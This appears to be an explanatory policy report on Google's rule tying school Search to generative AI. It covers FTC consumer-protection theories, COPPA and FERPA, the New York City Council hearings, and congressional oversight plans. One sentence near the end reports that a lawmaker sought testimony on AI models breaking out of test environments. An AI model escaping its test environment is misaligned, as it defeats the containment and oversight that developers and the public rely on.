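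Google usually argues that administrators have a choice. *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS* (Mir, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls that choice an ultimatum to accept generative AI or "de-google your school". Mir is right that the choice is a weak defense under antitrust law, because customers can nearly always escape a tie by refusing both products. In *International Salt* (1947), canning companies that leased the defendant's salt machines also had to buy its salt. The Supreme Court found the arrangement illegal even though the companies could have done without the machines. Choice matters much more in consumer protection law.

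### What the FTC would have to show under Section 5

Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the FTC challenge more conduct than the Justice Department can under the Sherman Act, because its ban on unfair methods of competition can cover conduct that the older antitrust laws don't. The FTC interpreted that ban broadly in a 2022 policy statement, when Khan was in charge, but the commissioners appointed since then may not share that view. The House members asked about Section 5's separate ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which doesn't require harm to a competitor.

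To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Congress wrote this test into the law in 1994.

Injury would be the hardest part for the FTC to prove. A small harm to a very large number of people can count as substantial, so the FTC wouldn't need to prove the "mass cognitive decline" that the parents allege. It would still need better evidence than the existing trials and safety tests, which don't show how often Google's AI harms real students. The FTC could demand Google's records of failures, and it might have a weak case without them.

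Whether consumers can avoid the injury depends on who counts as the consumer. A district can avoid AI Overviews by leaving Search off, but if it turns Search on, a sixth grader there and her parents can't avoid them. The FTC would probably say that the family is the consumer, which seems right, since the child is the one at risk. Google would reply that parents have always left decisions about textbooks and software to schools. That is true, but a school can't review an AI's answers in advance as it can a textbook.

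The best precedent is the FTC's 2022 case against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. The agency argued that Epic had acted unfairly by turning on voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers, whom strangers then bullied and harassed. Epic settled and had to turn chat off by default for them. The FTC could make a similar argument about Google's decision in August to turn on the Gemini tab in Classroom by default. But in Google's case a school administrator controlled the setting, and Google has since dropped that default. An investigation of the August decision would therefore mostly concern past conduct, while the Search rule, which upset people more, leaves everything off by default.

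Under the separate test for deception, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect the customer's decision. Google's blog post of 3 November is one possible example because it left out the condition on Search, but Phillips explained the condition to the New York Times the same day, so few administrators can have stayed misled for long.

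Google's claims about what its products can do deserve more attention. If Google told districts that it couldn't supply Search without AI Overviews when its engineers knew it could, that might well be deceptive, because the claim could lead a district to accept the AI. Phillips's phrase "deeply integrated" is probably too vague to be deceptive. The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for factual claims about their products. Google has said that its classroom technology improves results, but in its best trial, a trained adult checked every message from the AI tutor. If Google's salespeople cite that trial to sell schools an unsupervised chatbot, the FTC could fairly object.

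The FTC usually can't collect a fine for a first violation of this part of Section 5. It can get an order requiring the company to change its behavior, which is also what most of the schools are asking for.

### Children's privacy: who can consent

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives the FTC more specific rules to enforce, but it protects only children under 13. A company that runs an online service for children that young, or knows it is collecting their personal information, must tell parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent before collecting it. Each violation can cost the company more than $50,000.

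The FTC updated its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They must now have a written policy on how long they keep children's data, and they can't keep it indefinitely. They need separate consent to pass a child's data to another company unless the service depends on it.

The updated rule doesn't say when a school can consent for a parent. In 2024 the FTC proposed adding this, but it left it out of the final version because the Education Department was planning changes to the law on student records. Schools and companies therefore still rely on the FTC's guidance, which lets a school consent in the parents' place if the company uses the child's information only for the school's educational purposes and not for any other commercial purpose. The company must give the school the same notice it would give a parent, and must let the school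 see the information and have it deleted.

The FTC enforced these limits in 2023, when it accused Edmodo, an online classroom platform, of using children's information for advertising and of relying on schools to get parents' consent without properly explaining to the schools what that involved. Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay.

For Google, a lot may depend on whether a service is Core or Additional. If Google uses a twelve-year-old's conversations with Gemini, a Core Service, only to run the chatbot for her school, the district's consent is probably enough. Search is an Additional Service, and Google's terms make the district responsible for getting parents' consent before students under 18 use such services. If Google uses the student's searches for its own business, the district can't consent for her parents, and the FTC would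 want to know whether anyone had asked them.

This gives the House members' question about data some legal weight. A signature on a general technology form in September, before Google had explained what the AI in Search would do with a child's questions, might not satisfy the FTC. If the agency found a problem there, its case would be simpler than one based on any of the antitrust theories, and it could lead to fines.

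However, COPPA wouldn't require Google to remove AI from Search. The law controls what a company does with children's information, so Google could comply fully and still put an AI summary at the top of every results page. It also doesn't protect high school students, and parents can't sue under it.

### Student records

The other main privacy law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, covers the records that schools keep about students. Congress attached FERPA to federal education money, so its duties fall on the schools that receive the money and not directly on their suppliers. The Education Department, not the FTC, enforces the law and can, in theory, withhold the funds. If the House members wanted an investigation under FERPA, they sent their request to the wrong agencies. The FTC could still get involved indirectly if Google had promised schools to protect student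 records and broken that promise, which the agency could call deceptive.

A school normally needs a parent's written consent to share a student's records. It can share them with a company such as Google without consent if the company does work that the school's own staff would otherwise do. The school must keep direct control over how the company uses the records, and the company can't use them for anything else. If a company passes the records on improperly, the Education Department can bar the school from sharing records with it for at least five years. That would be a more serious penalty than a fine for Google Classroom, because it depends on schools.

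Parents can't enforce FERPA in court. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that people can't sue over FERPA violations under Section 1983, the civil rights law. The ruling doesn't block the parents suing in Texas, because their Section 1983 claim rests on the Constitution.

FERPA gives parents a right to see their child's education records within 45 days of asking the school. Conversations with Gemini in a school account may well count as education records if Google stores them on the school's behalf and they are about an identifiable student. Searches on Google.com probably don't, because Google handles them under its own terms. A parent concerned about Gemini's responses to their child could ask the school for the conversations now, without waiting for an agency or court to act.

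## What city, state and federal bodies have done so far

As of 5 December 2026, four days after the House members wrote to the Justice Department and the FTC, no government body appears to have announced an investigation of Google over the Search rule. The New York City Council has come closest, as its leaders have promised an oversight hearing, while most other officials have only written letters.

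### The New York City Council

The council first complained about the city's own plans. In June 2026, 29 of its 51 members signed a letter asking the mayor to pause AI in schools, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). They said the city's AI guidance for schools had not involved parents and teachers enough or addressed concerns about students' data. Two months later, Google opened the Gemini tab in Classroom to younger students.

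Twenty-nine votes are enough to pass a local law but not to override a veto, which takes 34. In September the mayor announced the city's moratorium, which gave the members much of what they wanted. It isn't clear how much their letter influenced him.

On 15 September the council held a hearing on screens and AI in schools. Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate (an elected watchdog who can introduce bills but can't vote on them), called the new policies a "first step, not a final word" (NYC Public Advocate press release, 2026). He pointed to falling reading and math scores and said schools should not let machines "co-opt our children's ability to learn and think critically". As with the Wall Street Journal's figures, nobody has shown that AI caused the fall.

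Google appeared before the council on 5 October, at a much larger hearing on the general risks of AI. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* (2026) described it in advance as a rare session of the full council, which would also review several legislative proposals. The hearing lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reported the city's claim that it was the first government in the world to hold such a hearing. That claim depends on a narrow definition of the hearing, since Congress has been questioning AI executives since 2023.

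Much of the attention went to catastrophic risk. Clark (2026), in *'I don't know'*, reported what the companies told Speaker Julie Menin about the chances that their products would kill everyone. Williams asked representatives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against, a question more relevant to the schools dispute. The NYC Public Advocate (2026) published his question the same day. For Google and schools, that guardrail may be an off switch for the AI in Search, because the company said a month later that it couldn't offer one.

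Council members could not have asked about the Search rule in October, so they have good reason to call Google back. They also seem to want a larger role. In *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*, McDonough (2026) described the council as trying to become a leader in AI regulation.

On 1 December, Council Member Shekar Krishnan said in an X post, which WCBM reproduced, that he and Menin had written to Google "to demand accountability" and would hold an oversight hearing. He accused Google of using a "monopoly on education tools in the classroom" to force AI on students. The parents' lawyers allege the same monopoly, but the council can hold a hearing without proving it.

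Krishnan did not give a date for the hearing, and the council doesn't appear to have set one since. If the council waits until spring, the Search rule may already be in effect.

The council can compel Google to attend, but if the company refused, the council would have to ask a state court to enforce the demand, which would take time. Google probably won't refuse, since it sent a representative in October and has large offices in the city.

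The city's education officials may be more useful witnesses. They said in November that they were contacting Google about the rule, so council members could ask them what the company has offered and which AI features students can still access. The council could also pass a local law requiring the school system to list those features publicly every year. The council has often required reports of this kind.

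### The states

No state attorney general or legislature appears to have acted on the Search rule. The closest action came in December 2025, eleven months before Google announced the rule, when attorneys general from across the country sent a letter warning Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies that their chatbots might be breaking state laws. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to respond to their demands for more safety measures, Bonifield reported for The Verge. They were especially concerned about children, but their letter covered chatbots in general.

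State attorneys general can sue under their own states' consumer protection laws, and they can enforce COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, on behalf of their residents. New Mexico sued Google over its school products in February 2020, accusing the company of collecting children's data without their parents' consent. A federal judge dismissed the case that year, largely because FTC guidance lets schools consent for parents, and the two sides settled in 2021 while the state was appealing.

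A new case might have a better chance of succeeding if it concerned Search, which Google's agreement with the school doesn't cover. But the state would first have to find out what Google does with children's searches.

State legislatures could deal with the Search rule more directly by requiring public schools to use only search engines that let them turn off generative AI. Google would then have to add that option or lose every public school in the state, and a requirement in one large state, such as California or New York, might well be enough to persuade it. No state has done this yet, but that means little because most legislatures don't meet in December.

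President Trump has tried to discourage states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court and told his advisers to propose a federal law overriding others. But he said the proposal should not override state laws on child safety or on how state governments buy and use AI. A state law about search engines in public schools would probably fit at least one of those exceptions.

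### Other letters from Congress

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who helped write COPPA, objected to the Search rule before the House members did. On 9 November, six days after Google announced the rule, he demanded that the company reverse it. He said Google was putting schools in an "impossible position", according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026). CBS described the rule as blocking Search for accounts that don't provide apps such as Google Classroom, but that description goes further than anything Google announced.

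Markey asked whether Google would let schools turn off AI features and chatbots without losing Search. He also asked for any research or testing on the safety of its AI tools and their effects on students' mental health, according to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026). His letter has fewer questions but covers the main points that the two senators raised in October and the House members in December. Google does not appear to have published an answer.

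According to the same article, a spokesperson for Google's parent company, Alphabet, told CBS that it cannot provide Search to schools without also enabling its AI services. That statement is more definite than Phillips's remark that Search and AI are "deeply integrated", and would give the FTC a better argument for deception if it proved false.

In June, before Google changed anything in Classroom, three other senators had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for better evidence on AI in K-12 education. Democrats Lisa Blunt Rochester and Tim Kaine and Republican Tommy Tuberville wanted GAO, which investigates federal programs and policy for Congress, to study the subject. Their letter, published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), doesn't mention Google.

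The senators cited the Stanford review by Fesler and colleagues and said it was unclear whether short-term gains from AI turn into lasting learning. Among other things, they asked:

- whether general chatbots and tools made for schools affect learning differently;
- how often students use AI for homework, and who supervises them;
- whether schools have to approve AI tools before teachers use them;
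- how much states and districts are spending on AI and on training teachers to use it.

The first question is especially relevant to Google, which offers students both an ordinary chatbot and Guided Learning. The question about approval applies to the August rollout of the Gemini tab. The senators also asked about students with disabilities, who have received little attention in the argument over Search. Some of these students use AI to simplify a text or to speak for them, and some teachers use it to draft the legal plans that set out a disabled student's support. A district that blocks all AI could take important help away from students who use it in these ways.

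The GAO doesn't appear to have published anything in response yet, and its reports often take a year or more. It can't order Google to change a product, but it could survey schools across the country. Its findings might also be harder to dismiss than those of a committee run by one party, because a Republican signed the request.

### Have the Justice Department and the FTC answered?

Neither agency appears to have responded publicly to the House members, but by 5 December they had had the letter for only four days, and they often take weeks to reply to members of Congress. A reply may say only that the agency has received the letter and can't discuss whether it is investigating.

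The first sign of an investigation could easily come from someone other than the agencies. Alphabet must disclose important legal proceedings to its shareholders. If Google formally objected to an FTC demand for documents, the FTC would normally publish the objection. School districts and rival AI companies that received demands might also talk about them. If the agencies decide not to investigate, they may never announce that decision.

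In September 2025 the FTC ordered Google's parent company, Alphabet, and six other companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' attention, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots. The orders are part of a general study, and the FTC doesn't appear to have published its findings.

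These questions overlap with those Hawley and Blumenthal asked Google in October. Unlike the senators, the FTC could require Google to answer, so it may already know a good deal about how the company checks whether Gemini misses signs that a teenager is in danger.

It's less clear whether Google's response to the FTC had to cover Gemini in school accounts, since the FTC asked about companions and Google says it designed Gemini not to be one. The Gemini tab for younger students also didn't exist when the FTC sent the orders. The FTC could send Google a second order about schools, which might be the quickest way to give the House members part of what they want. But that wouldn't help with the Search rule, because none of these questions is about whether schools can have Search without AI.

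### The administration's policy on AI in schools

The House members are asking for help from an administration that wants more AI in schools. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to teach students about AI and bring it into education where appropriate. He set up a White House task force and a national AI competition for students, and told officials to form partnerships with AI companies. That July, the Education Department told schools they could spend federal grants on AI, including AI tutoring, as long as they followed existing law. It said teachers should lead the use of AI and schools should protect students' data.

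Google signed a White House pledge to support AI education, and in September 2025 Pichai told the task force that the company was offering its education version of Gemini to every American high school. An FTC finding that such products harm students would embarrass the White House as well as Google.

The antitrust complaint is easier for the administration to accept because its Justice Department is already asking an appeals court for stronger remedies against Google's search monopoly. Officials could also support an off switch for the AI in Search without changing their education policy. The president's order encourages schools to use AI but doesn't require it, and federal law bars the Education Department from controlling what schools teach. Republicans also usually defend local decisions, such as a district's choice to have search links without AI summaries.

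The Education Department doesn't appear to have commented on the Search rule. It has no power over competition, but it enforces FERPA, the student records law, and could ask what happens to students' conversations with Gemini. It isn't in a strong position to take on more work because the administration cut its staff by nearly half in 2025 and wants to close the department.

### Congress from January 2027

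When Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January, the lawmakers who have been writing to Google will belong to the party that controls the subpoenas. The most senior Democrat on a committee usually becomes its chair, though the party can choose someone else. These committees have the best claim to the subject:

| Committee | Top Democrat in 2026 | Relevant responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin | The Justice Department and antitrust law |
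| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone | The FTC and children's online privacy |
| House Education and Workforce | Bobby Scott | Schools and student records |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | The FTC and children's online privacy |
| Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats | Schools |
| Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations | Richard Blumenthal | Almost any subject, including private companies |

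None of the six appears to have promised a hearing on Google's AI in schools. Blumenthal's next steps matter most, because he has already sent the company a letter with nine questions and no answers have been published. He has previously chaired the investigations subcommittee, which gives its chair unusually broad power to issue subpoenas. If he becomes chair again, he could subpoena Google for the answers. Hawley's support would make it hard for Google to dismiss the inquiry as partisan.

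The Senate's education committee has held a hearing on AI in classrooms. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that AI companies had the right incentives to help students learn, according to his office. He also said he didn't think there was "any way to overhype the damage" AI had done to children's ability to succeed. The research doesn't support a claim that strong, since well-designed AI tutors have helped students in several trials. Blunt Rochester, the top Democrat on the education subcommittee, has been more careful, and her questions to the GAO would be a better basis for a hearing.

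In the House, Raskin has already been pressing the Justice Department about antitrust enforcement. In February, he and Jerrold Nadler, the top Democrat on the antitrust subcommittee, asked Attorney General Pam Bondi for a briefing on the Antitrust Division (Raskin and Nadler, 2026). As chair, Raskin could ask officials what they did with the letter about Google, although the department rarely discusses open investigations, even with the committee that oversees it. Nadler did not run for re-election, so someone else will lead the subcommittee's work.

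When Casar earlier wanted AI executives to testify about their models breaking out of test environments, he had to ask Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to arrange hearings with the committees, according to his office. He asked in a letter that Balint also signed. When the majority changes in January, they can take the same kind of request to a speaker from their own party.

Calls to investigate Google over AI in schools will compete for time with many other investigations. Hendrix and Jackson sort the technology investigations that lawmakers have announced into ten categories, including data centers, surveillance and Elon Musk's companies. No category is specifically about schools, but they last updated the list on 24 November, a week before the House members wrote. On 23 November, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation"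 of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Klawans (2026), in *Who will Democrats investigate in the new Congress?*, puts Trump's administration and family at the center of the party's plans.

Corporate lawyers nevertheless expect Congress to pay more attention to companies. Siskel, McQuaid and Le (2026), three partners at Latham & Watkins, wrote *Corporate leaders should prepare for a new era of congressional scrutiny*. K&L Gates (2026) advised companies in *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* that the risk would depend on who leads each committee. Before the election, another firm, Wiley, had told technology companies in *No Matter Who Wins* to expect inquiries into harm to consumers under either party. Law firms sell help with congressional investigations, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

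A hearing on Google in schools would fit that description and, unlike most of the Democrats' other plans, would probably attract Republicans as well. Hawley has criticized Google's school products, and Tuberville has asked for a study of AI in classrooms.

Even a willing chair would struggle to do much before the Search rule takes effect. New committees spend part of January choosing members and adopting rules, and companies often negotiate for weeks about what they must hand over. A letter from a chair could get a faster answer, because Google would know a subpoena might follow. Congress could also pass a law requiring an AI off switch, but that would take much longer and would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
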